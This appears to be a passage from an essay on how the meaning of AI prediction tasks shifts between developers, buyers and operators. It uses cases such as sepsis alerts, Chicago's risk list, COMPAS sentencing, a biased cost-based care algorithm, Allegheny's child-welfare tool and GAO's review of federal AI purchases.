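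A hospital system in San Diego uses a sepsis model, *COMPOSER*, that sends alerts to nurses. According to *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, the hospitals agreed on a standard set of responses in advance, and nurses dismissed only 5.9% of the alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared two emergency departments before and after the launch and found that in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. Patients got antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55% of cases where a nurse reported telling the doctor or other provider. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and nurses may have spoken up about the more obvious cases. Still, the results suggest that a developer can plan for some of the work that Duke's nurses had to invent.

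### Too little room to adapt

Google's eye-screening project in Thailand, which began in 2018, is an example of what happens when operators have less freedom. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with the disease. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes, sent the images to an eye doctor, and sometimes waited weeks for an answer. Google's model could grade an image while the patient was still in the clinic.

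For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The developers had designed the system to reject images that were too poor to grade safely. Many clinics could not darken a room properly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images. Under the study's rules, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at a hospital, even if the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. The trip could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses responded by discouraging patients from taking part.

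The rejection rule protected patients from a bad grade, but it didn't account for the travel a rejection could require. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that the company changed the rule so that specialists reviewed a rejected image together with the patient's records before anybody had to travel. The change restored the human discretion that the first version had removed, but gave it to specialists rather than nurses.

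The screening programme then produced much better evidence. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients screened in Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and a retina specialist checked every image as a precaution. So the trouble in the clinics had more to do with lighting, travel and a rule about what to do when the model couldn't grade an image than with the model's ability to detect disease.

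### From likely victims to possible suspects

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began to use a list of people at high risk of gun violence. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model behind it, which estimated each person's chance of being murdered. The model looked at the people each person had been arrested with, and at those people's own co-arrestees, and counted how many in each group later became homicide victims. The department reviewed the results and put 426 people on the first list.

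*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot for RAND. The department gave the list to the commanders of its 22 districts and told them to tailor their response, but gave them little guidance on what would help. In one district, the commander or a deputy visited people at home with someone from a charity that arranged services. Most districts only told officers to make contact, either by visiting people on the list or when they came across them. The researchers also observed 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answered for crime in their areas, and nobody mentioned the list in 33 of them.

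The department would not choose people for the list at random, so the evaluators had to build a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave most weight to those who resembled the people on the list in age, arrests, links and risk score. The weighted group was statistically equivalent to 273 people. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list appeared, but the evaluators found similar falls when they pretended that the programme had started in any of the six months before, so the decline had begun before the programme did.

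People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed in the following year. They were more likely to have contact with the police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police officials explained the arrests by saying that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting, although the list came from a model of who might be killed.

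That last result is fragile. It rests on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group, and the evaluators' figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 6.7. They also tested five outcomes, and if those tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 7% of the time.

Saunders and colleagues raise the possibility that the arrests may also have been beneficial, if the police caught people who had shot somebody. They found no convincing sign that the list had provoked more violence. But someone the department had identified as a likely victim could now expect more police attention without being any safer. The department kept revising the model and retired the programme in 2019.

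The officers had some excuse, because the task's meaning had already changed before the list reached the districts. The pilot was supposed to find people at risk of taking part in gun violence "either as victims or perpetrators", but the first model predicted only victims. The officers then changed the meaning again to suit their own work. This did not correct the earlier change, because the model had not been fitted to find people who shoot.

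### From treatment planning to sentencing

COMPAS is a risk assessment that draws on a person's criminal record and an interview. Its developer, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders and plan their treatment. Some American courts then started attaching its scores to the reports judges read before sentencing.

Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS scores in his sentencing in Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the trial judge referred to them when refusing probation. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy because COMPAS's developer kept its method secret, that the scores described groups and not him, and that the tool improperly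 took account of his sex.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected the challenge. A judge may consider the scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and must have independent reasons for the sentence. The court also required the scores to come with written warnings, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). One warning is that the developer intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. Another is that Wisconsin had not yet finished checking the tool's accuracy on its own population.

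Permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. A judge may use a score when considering whether somebody can live safely in the community under supervision. If the judge decides they can't, the alternative is usually prison.

Whether the change harmed Loomis is disputed. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores, but nobody can rerun the hearing to check. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* and wrote separately that judges should explain on the record how they reasoned about the tool. That would at least let later courts examine how judges used the scores in future cases.

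The developer also knew about the new use and came to accept it. In 2013 Northpointe's founder, Tim Brennan, testified at another Wisconsin defendant's appeal hearing that he hadn't designed COMPAS for sentencing but had gradually become more open to the idea. After the ruling, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

### Three questions for telling repair from misuse

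The Duke nurses and the Chicago officers both used predictions in ways the developers hadn't planned. A buyer who wants to encourage changes like the nurses' and stop changes like the officers' could ask whether the change serves the original need, whether the buyer and the developer can see it, and whether anyone has measured the errors again for the new use.

| Change | Serves the original need? | Visible to buyer and developer? | Errors measured for the new use? |
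|---|---|---|---|
| Duke nurses read the record before calling | Yes, if they do it quickly | After observation and interviews | Not separately |
| Duke nurses wait for more results | Doubtful | After interviews | No |
| Thai specialists review rejected images before patients travel | Yes | Yes | Partly, in the later study |
| Chicago officers look for suspects on the list | Partly | Police leaders knew of it | No |
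| Wisconsin judges consult COMPAS | Disputed | Yes | Not in Wisconsin by 2016 |

The need is easiest to judge when everyone agrees on it, as they did at Duke, where everyone wanted to prevent deaths from sepsis. When the need was vague or disputed from the start, operators can claim that almost any change serves it. A Chicago officer, for example, could fairly say that catching people who shoot others reduces gun violence. It helps to ask whether the change benefits or harms the person the prediction describes. The nurse called to help the patient on the red card, while the officer's search was against the interests of the person on the list.

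Noticing that a task has changed can take a lot of work. At Duke, an anthropologist with independent funding spent more than 30 hours observing staff and did 27 interviews. Few buyers of AI study its use this closely, and a log of clicks would not have recorded why a nurse waited. But noticing a change offers little protection if the only people who can see it are the ones who want it. In the nH Predict case, managers allegedly set targets that turned an estimate of a patient's stay into a limit, and the insurer owned the company that supplied the tool. If so, the buyer and the developer would both have known about the change. This suggests that patients and their doctors also need to be able to see such changes.

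Errors need a fresh look because the same mistake can cost far more in a new use. Let p be the chance that a prediction about somebody is right, B the benefit of acting when it is, and H the harm of acting when it isn't. Acting does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H)

Suppose a corrections department uses a score to offer places on a treatment course. If a well-placed offer does nine times as much good as a wasted one does harm, the department should offer a place to anyone with at least a 10% chance of reoffending. Suppose a judge then uses the same score to add a year in prison, and an unnecessary year does four times as much harm as a necessary one does good. The judge would need to be at least 80% sure that the person would reoffend. A tool that sorts people well around the 10% threshold may be useless for finding those above 80%, and a test designed for the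 first use might not show this.

The Chicago figures show that the same list can be accurate enough for offering help but not for identifying suspects. Three of the 426 people on the list, or 0.7%, were killed within a year. If a visit to offer help would prevent such a death, the visits would be worth making as long as saving a life matters at least 141 times as much as bothering somebody who was in no danger, which most people would probably accept. But only nine of the 426 were arrested for a shooting. If arrests are a fair guide, an officer who treated everyone on the list as a suspect would have been wrong about at least 97% of them.

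Wisconsin's required warnings tell judges to be careful with a score, but not whether to adjust it up or down, or by how much. A study of how often people with each score reoffended in Wisconsin would be more useful, though judges would still have to decide how much harm a mistaken year in prison does.

Developers can check a system this way when it moves to a new place. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the Duke model on 205,005 emergency department visits in another health system. Across its four sites, the model had a 91% to 96% chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it. Such tests are useful because, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, independent evaluations found that the first version of Epic's widely used sepsis model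 performed poorly. But Valan and colleagues used past records, so they could not measure whether nurses at the new hospitals would read the chart, choose a good moment and get the doctor to listen.

Operators should be able to make small adjustments, such as asking a busy doctor whether this is a good time, without a validation study. If they had to prove the value of each one, they would stop making them or stop mentioning them. A reasonable rule might be to measure again when the prediction leads to a different kind of action, applies to different people, or shifts the harm from a mistake onto someone new. Under that rule, the nurses could have started reading records on the first day, but waiting for more results would have required a check, because the patient would bear the harm of a delay. Police would have needed evidence before using the Chicago list to find suspects, as would courts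 before using COMPAS at sentencing.

The rule would also let the storm inspectors visit homes on the flooded street, provided they recorded what they found. Their 20 visits would give the agency a sample of homes with no red dot and a count of how many were unfit, which its model couldn't provide. If the agency reprimanded the inspectors for missing their target of dots, it would probably not get such a count again.

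## Is the choice of what to predict where most meaning changes?

In the invented storm, even a perfect detector of roof damage would have led inspectors to only 30 unfit homes in 60 visits. Some people conclude from cases like this that once the developer has chosen the target variable, training and better manuals can do little, because the score already measures the wrong thing. Others think most of the change in meaning builds up while the system is in use. If UnitedHealth's managers did turn nH Predict's estimates into limits, more accurate estimates would not have prevented that.

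The disagreement affects how a buyer should spend its money. If the choice of target determines most of the task's meaning, the buyer should pay for good labels before the developer trains anything. If meaning changes in use, the buyer should keep some of the budget for watching operators after launch.

### Medical costs in place of medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial product. The product uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much their care will cost the following year. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this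 type to about 200 million people a year.

Cost was a reasonable thing to predict because insurers record it well, sicker people usually cost more, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost to judge the accuracy of ten leading algorithms, including this one, so a hospital that consulted the Society's comparison would have seen every product tested against the same proxy.

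The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

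Yet the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The two findings are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicted spending accurately would reproduce that gap.

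To see how much the gap mattered, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which would not be available when a model makes its prediction.

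The researchers tested the target more fairly by training three new models in the same way to predict different things. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. But the group chosen by illness accounted for only 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by total cost, so the original target was the right one for a hospital that only wanted to find expensive patients.

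The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost. Under the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With the new target, that difference fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### What the doctors changed

Because the score did not decide who joined the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues could also check how far the people using the score had corrected its mistakes. They compared the patients who enrolled, about 1.3% of the sample, with same-sized groups chosen by other rules.

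| How the hospital chooses the 1.3% | Black share of the group | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| As it actually did | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each level of the original score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each level of the original score | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

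Choosing patients at random at each score level would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and choosing the sickest at each level would have produced one that was 26.9% Black. The actual group was 19.2% Black, about a tenth of the way from the first figure to the second. The hospital also did no better than chance at finding patients with many illnesses. Doctors didn't fully control who was chosen, since eligibility also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home.

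The last two rows support the view that the choice of target matters most. Predicting health instead of cost raises the share of illness reached from 4.7% to 7.6%, and the hospital's staff did not make up the difference.

But the third row complicates their argument. It keeps the original cost scores and the number of patients enrolled at each level, and changes only which patients the hospital picks. That change alone reaches 6.4% of all chronic conditions, nearly twice the actual figure. So doctors could have achieved much more with a badly chosen score if they had also seen a good estimate of illness, though somebody would still have had to build that estimate with health as its target.

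### Sepsis that clinicians had already noticed

Epic Systems sells the record software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems were using in 2021. In 2018 it released a model to predict sepsis. TechTarget quotes a spokesperson who said the model was meant to find the "harder to recognize patients who otherwise might have been missed".

The training labels described a different group of patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who evaluated the model, objected that hospitals bill in different ways and that "clinicians miss sepsis". If clinicians missed a patient's sepsis and the hospital didn't bill for it, the model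 would learn to treat similar patients as not having sepsis.

Singh's team tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh's team got 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

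Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it begins. Another evaluation lends this some support. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that researchers who identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, an approach much closer to Epic's, found an AUC of 0.83. Those researchers studied different patients, though, so the definition may explain only part of the gap.

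In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the model could detect sepsis before clinicians did. They evaluated the same model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time counting only the predictions made before a certain point.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
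|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. If predictions made after that order don't count, the model did slightly worse than guessing. About 5% of its flags were right, which is roughly the share of all patients who had sepsis, so a flag gave a clinician almost no information. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and Kamran and colleagues describe this sort of prediction as looking over clinicians' shoulders.

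Part of the drop came from having less information earlier in a stay. The score of a simple comparison model that didn't use clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But Epic's score fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, which suggests that Epic's model relied more on what clinicians had already done.

One hospital apparently got some benefit from Epic's early-warning flags, even though the case for blaming the target looks strong. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the flag to emergency staff for some patients and also notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director credited "people, process and technology working in concert". She had an interest in defending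 the product, and the trial can't separate the flag's effect from the pharmacist's. Still, the trial suggests that a hospital can arrange its work so that even a poor predictor speeds up treatment.

### Sepsis under a new definition

Epic released a second version in 2022, so the Michigan figures no longer apply to hospitals that have switched. The new version is trained on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines signs of organ failure with suspected infection, and health systems adapt the model to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 organisations still used the original.

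In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version of the model had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

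False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases counted, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That was about twice the original's 7% to 14%, but still meant about three to seven false alarms for each correct alert.

The 60% figure also leaves out some of the fastest cases. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as cases with no usable warning lowers the share the system caught to about 42%.

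It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new target, because Epic also changed the type of model and allowed local tuning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* addresses part of the question by testing one version of the model against three definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts health system. Clinicians could not see the scores, so alerts could not influence who got treated.

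In these records, 5,832 cases met the Sepsis-3 definition, 2,366 met the definition behind the federal measure of hospital quality, and 3,881 met the one used for public health surveillance. At balanced alert thresholds, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, compared with 6.8% under the quality measure and 5.9% under the surveillance definition. If a hospital bought the model to improve its federal quality results, a larger share of its alerts would therefore be false alarms under the quality measure than under Sepsis-3.

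The new label also keeps some of the old problem. Wong and colleagues' study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if the patient had a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis clinicians never suspected therefore counted as not having it. Epic said it wanted to find these patients, but neither version's published accuracy can show whether it does.

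Timing is also a problem. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the four-system study, the median correct alert came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before that point, so in some hospitals a typical alert might arrive after a clinician would want to act. But eight cases can't represent every hospital. At one of the four systems, half of the sepsis patients met the definition within 3.7 hours of arrival, so most of them had not yet arrived seven hours before they met it.

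### Labels that experts would not accept

Even when everyone agrees on the category, a label may record only someone's opinion about it. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers at a major American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools for radiology. All five had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them.

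The managers re-examined the labels and found a good deal of hidden uncertainty. A label records an expert's answer but not how the expert would normally reach it. A radiologist unsure about a shadow might look up an older scan, read the patient's history or ask a colleague. If the labellers skipped these steps, the hospital's own specialists had little reason to accept their answers as the truth.

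Suppose a tool agrees with its labels on 95 scans out of 100, but only 80 of the labels are right. If each scan either shows the disease or doesn't, the tool is right on between 75 and 85 scans. It reaches 85 only if all five disagreements are on scans with wrong labels. A buyer who sees only the 95% figure can't tell that the tool's accuracy is between 75% and 85%, or where in that range it falls.

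This discovery took time. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, by Levina, Lebovitz and Lifshitz-Assaf, describes an 11-month investigation of the hospital's pilot studies. The labels already existed, so the managers could have asked at the first sales meeting who had made them and how.

Earlier decisions and constraints also shape the choice of labels. Zając (2024), in *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI*, studied work on a chest X-ray tool for Denmark and Kenya. Before anyone marked an image, regulation, commercial pressure and disagreements between specialists had limited which labels a dataset could contain. The car-finance company reached its credit-score target through a similar series of compromises. So even if most of the meaning changes when the target is chosen, a buyer who reviews only the developer's final choice may be too late to influence it.

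### A two-year forecast and a child's safety tonight

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-abuse hotline decide whether the county should investigate each report. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. The score, based on government records about the family, estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years.

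For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed hotline workers and supervisors and watched them make decisions. The workers were mainly trying to judge whether a child was safe now or would be in the near future. They knew the tool predicted outcomes further in the future, which was one reason they disagreed with it.

Suppose a neighbour reports that a toddler is alone in a flat tonight. The report may get a low score because the family has never dealt with the county and has almost no records. A report that a teenager is skipping school could get a high score if the family has years of earlier cases. Both scores could be good forecasts of removal, but a worker would be wrong to send investigators to the teenager first.

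The county could reasonably defend its choice, because a worker on the phone can ask about tonight but can't read years of records in a few minutes. The county presented the score as a supplement to workers' judgement, but it also made investigation the default for the highest scores, unless a supervisor overrode it. Under that policy, a high forecast for the next two years created a presumption that today's call should be investigated, even though the model's target hadn't changed.

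Workers often resisted the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of decisions. If the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The workers' decisions reduced the difference to nine points. This doesn't prove that their decisions were better, because nobody knows which uninvestigated children were in danger. Checking the decisions against later removals from home wouldn't prove it either, because that would judge the workers by the target they had questioned.

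A technical fault provided another test by causing the tool to show some wrong scores for a time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them which scores were wrong. The hotline workers seem to have corrected their tool more than the doctors in the cost study did, possibly because they had just heard about the child on the phone and could compare that with the score.

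### When someone could have noticed

| System | What the score estimated | What its users wanted to know | When the difference could have been seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care programme | Next year's medical costs | Who needs extra care | When anyone compared scores with records of illness |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Sepsis that clinicians would recognise and bill for | Sepsis they might miss | When Epic defined the labels; in figures, once researchers excluded late predictions |
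| Radiology tools | What the labelling experts would answer | What is wrong with the patient | When a buyer asked how the experts had made the labels |
| Allegheny tool | Removal from home within two years | Whether the child is safe now | Before launch, from the description of the target |

In each case the difference existed before any operator saw a score, which is good evidence that the choice of target can greatly change a task's meaning. As in the storm, ordinary accuracy checks would have missed the difference.

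Three of the targets also describe how an institution responded to a problem, since institutions keep good records of their own actions. Medical costs record the care that patients received, billing codes record the sepsis that clinicians recognised, and removals record what courts decided. Such labels are worst at describing the people whom the institution has overlooked, who may be the ones who most need a new system. A buyer could therefore ask of any proposed target whether it could miss someone with a serious need because no one had helped them.

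The four cases give weaker support to the claim that nothing done later can help. In the cost study, doctors closed about a tenth of the gap, but with a good estimate of illness they could have chosen much better from the same scores. Hotline workers changed the outcome considerably. At MetroHealth, a flag and a call to the pharmacist sped up treatment. A better target also did not fully fix Epic's model. The new version still raises mostly false alarms, and its labels depend on clinicians' suspicions.

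### The cases that get published

Researchers didn't pick these systems at random, and a bad target is one of the easier faults to find. Obermeyer and colleagues could test several targets on stored records once they had access to the data. With Sepsis Watch, someone had to observe or interview nurses to find out that a nurse waits for more results before calling a doctor.

Suppose 100 AI purchases fail, half because of a bad prediction target and half because of how people used the system. If researchers discover and publish 40% of the target failures but only 10% of the use failures, they will publish 20 target failures and five use failures. A reader of these cases would conclude that the target was to blame 80% of the time.

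Fieldworkers can have the opposite bias. They spend their time with operators, so they may notice changes in use but never see a developer choose the labels. Courts found a new use for COMPAS scores while the tool's target stayed the same, and someone who had studied only COMPAS and nH Predict might conclude that the choice of target hardly matters.

A fairer count would start with a group of purchases when the contracts are signed, before anyone knows which will fail. The buyer, the developer and some future operators would each say what the system should do with the same 20 invented cases, such as a flooded house with a sound roof. They would answer again after the developer had chosen the target, after training, and six months into use. Researchers could then see at which step the answers changed, both in purchases that failed and in those that turned out well.

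## Can written requirements preserve the meaning?

People who think intent gets lost at handoffs want the buyer to write down its requirements and test the finished system against them. US government agencies offer a good test of this approach because they put their requirements into contracts, and congressional auditors can later read those contracts and ask officials what went wrong.

### Thirteen federal purchases

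For its 2026 review, GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. They belonged to 13 AI purchases by the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. GAO also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department. It chose the 13 purchases for variety, from face matching at airports to software that helps detect seizures, and describes the sample as nongeneralizable, so readers can't use it to estimate how often federal AI purchases go wrong.

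GAO found that all five agencies struggled with requirements, but it found the same for slow procurement, unclear prices and the shortage of experts. GAO started with problems that most of the agencies had raised, sorted them into six areas, and then checked that each area was a problem at all five. The review therefore can't show which problem did the most harm, and the individual cases are more informative than the unanimous finding.

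### Project Maven

The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to search drone footage for objects analysts had no time to look for. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now uses Maven to scan imagery for potential targets, which people then assess. Agency officials told GAO that the Department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible.

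The team used agile software development. It planned every week, delivered in 90-day cycles, and expected to adjust the product as users tried it. This depended on weekly deliveries from vendors, but the officials found they couldn't enforce these because the contracts contained no clear requirements. If a contract requires only "computer vision support", for instance, a vendor that delivers a poor model three weeks late has still met the requirement.

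The officials wrote increasingly detailed AI requirements into later contracts. When GAO spoke to them, they were adding metrics and model performance requirements before awarding the next contracts, so they could compare what vendors delivered with what users needed. They also gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases.

Starting with a loose requirement may have been justified. In 2017 officials could hardly have known which objects a model would find reliably in drone footage, so a precise requirement would have been partly a guess. The early models gave them a basis for a better one. If so, the later contracts recorded both what the buyer had first wanted and what it had learned from working with developers.

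GAO's account comes from the buyer's side, though, and includes no figures on whether the later models served analysts better. A performance requirement can also be precise about the wrong thing. Suppose ten of the 1,000 vehicles in a test set are camouflaged missile launchers. A model that finds 950 of the ordinary vehicles and none of the launchers has a recall of 95%. It would pass a requirement to find 90% of vehicles but be useless to an analyst looking for launchers.

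### What the paperwork left out

FEMA staff noticed that the agency's damage model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions that looked different from those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of their comments. FEMA then chose to keep the vendor for another 12 months, so colleagues elsewhere could have ordered damage maps under the same contract without knowing about either weakness. By February 2026 the agency had retired the damage assessment effort.

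Confusing one type of dwelling with another could matter a great deal, because a mobile home and a brick house might look equally damaged from the air when only the brick house is safe to sleep in. FEMA's staff had learned distinctions like this by using the system, and a page of notes would have preserved them. The loss view's remedy therefore looks strongest here, although nobody could have put this knowledge into the original requirement, because the staff gained it after the purchase.

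The Department of Veterans Affairs bought software to search veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The department retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials there didn't write down what they had learned either, even though the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. GAO recommended that four agencies require their staff to collect such lessons. All four agreed, and GAO lists the recommendations as open.

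FEMA also bought a generative AI tool to help communities draft plans for reducing damage from future disasters. A new contract would have taken too long to meet the deadlines, so officials ordered the tool through an existing one. Using the existing contract limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve its planning features. FEMA has since retired this tool too, though GAO doesn't connect its retirement with the missing tests.

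The maintenance chatbot that GSA received without asking for it is harder to explain on the loss view, because GSA had no intent that the vendor could have lost. GSA also had no requirement to test the chatbot against. If it gave a building manager bad advice about a boiler, the manager could call it useless, but GSA would have trouble showing that the vendor had broken a promise.

### The price of precision

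A buyer could respond to these cases by writing everything down before signing. But senior leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the standard federal rules can already take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. At that pace, they said, agencies are no longer buying innovation. Army officials also complained that the habit of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it didn't reflect the realities of AI.

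The Trump administration agrees. In a White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

Requirements that specify a method can become outdated much faster than those that state a need. "Find the homes that are unfit to live in" will still describe the storm agency's need in two years. "Classify aerial photographs with a model trained on at least 10,000 labelled roofs" may describe an obsolete method by then, and a bidder with a better method would have to give it up or lose the contract. An agency that wants its requirements to last is better off specifying the need and leaving the method open.

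Writing precise requirements also takes technical expertise. Officials working on a tool for veterans' benefit claims said they had struggled to set criteria for comparing bids because they lacked technical experts. The 18 published specification methods are least helpful for the same step, turning a need into a prediction task.

### Paying for results

Federal guidance now favours outcomes over prescribed methods. Agencies have traditionally used a statement of work, which tells the contractor what to do and often how to do it. The main guidance document, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, strongly encourages two alternatives. A performance work statement describes the results an agency needs and how it will measure them, while a statement of objectives gives only the goals and lets bidders propose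 the rest.

In the storm example, a statement of work might tell the developer to detect roof damage in aerial images. A performance work statement might instead require that inspectors find at least 45 of the first 60 homes they visit from the list unfit to live in. The roof model would fail because inspectors would find about 30. To do better, the developer might have to add flood maps or street-level photographs, which the agency had not thought to ask for.

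But a developer could also reach 45 by listing only the 60 most obviously wrecked homes, which would leave the other 55 unfit homes off the list. To prevent this, the agency would also have to inspect some homes that the model didn't flag. The guidance tells agencies to consider carefully whether their metrics are "correctly tied to desired business and mission outcomes" before attaching payments to them. That is sensible advice, but following it takes the same knowledge of the job as writing a good requirement.

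The guidance is stronger on testing. Agencies must test proposed systems before choosing one, as far as practicable, and contracts must let them keep evaluating the system afterwards. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data that they define themselves and the vendor can't see, and that match the data in real use as closely as possible. This makes it hard for a vendor to tune a model to the test, but the roof model would still pass if the agency's hidden photographs were labeled for roof damage.

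Operators come into the process late. A memo from the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to prepare purchases with a team from several fields, such as contracting, cybersecurity, privacy, law and budgeting. The list allows for other expertise "as necessary" but doesn't mention the people who will use the system. Their feedback appears only in the advice on managing a contract after the award, as something for agencies to consider where practicable. An agency could follow the whole memo without asking an inspector what "damaged" means until the model was in use.

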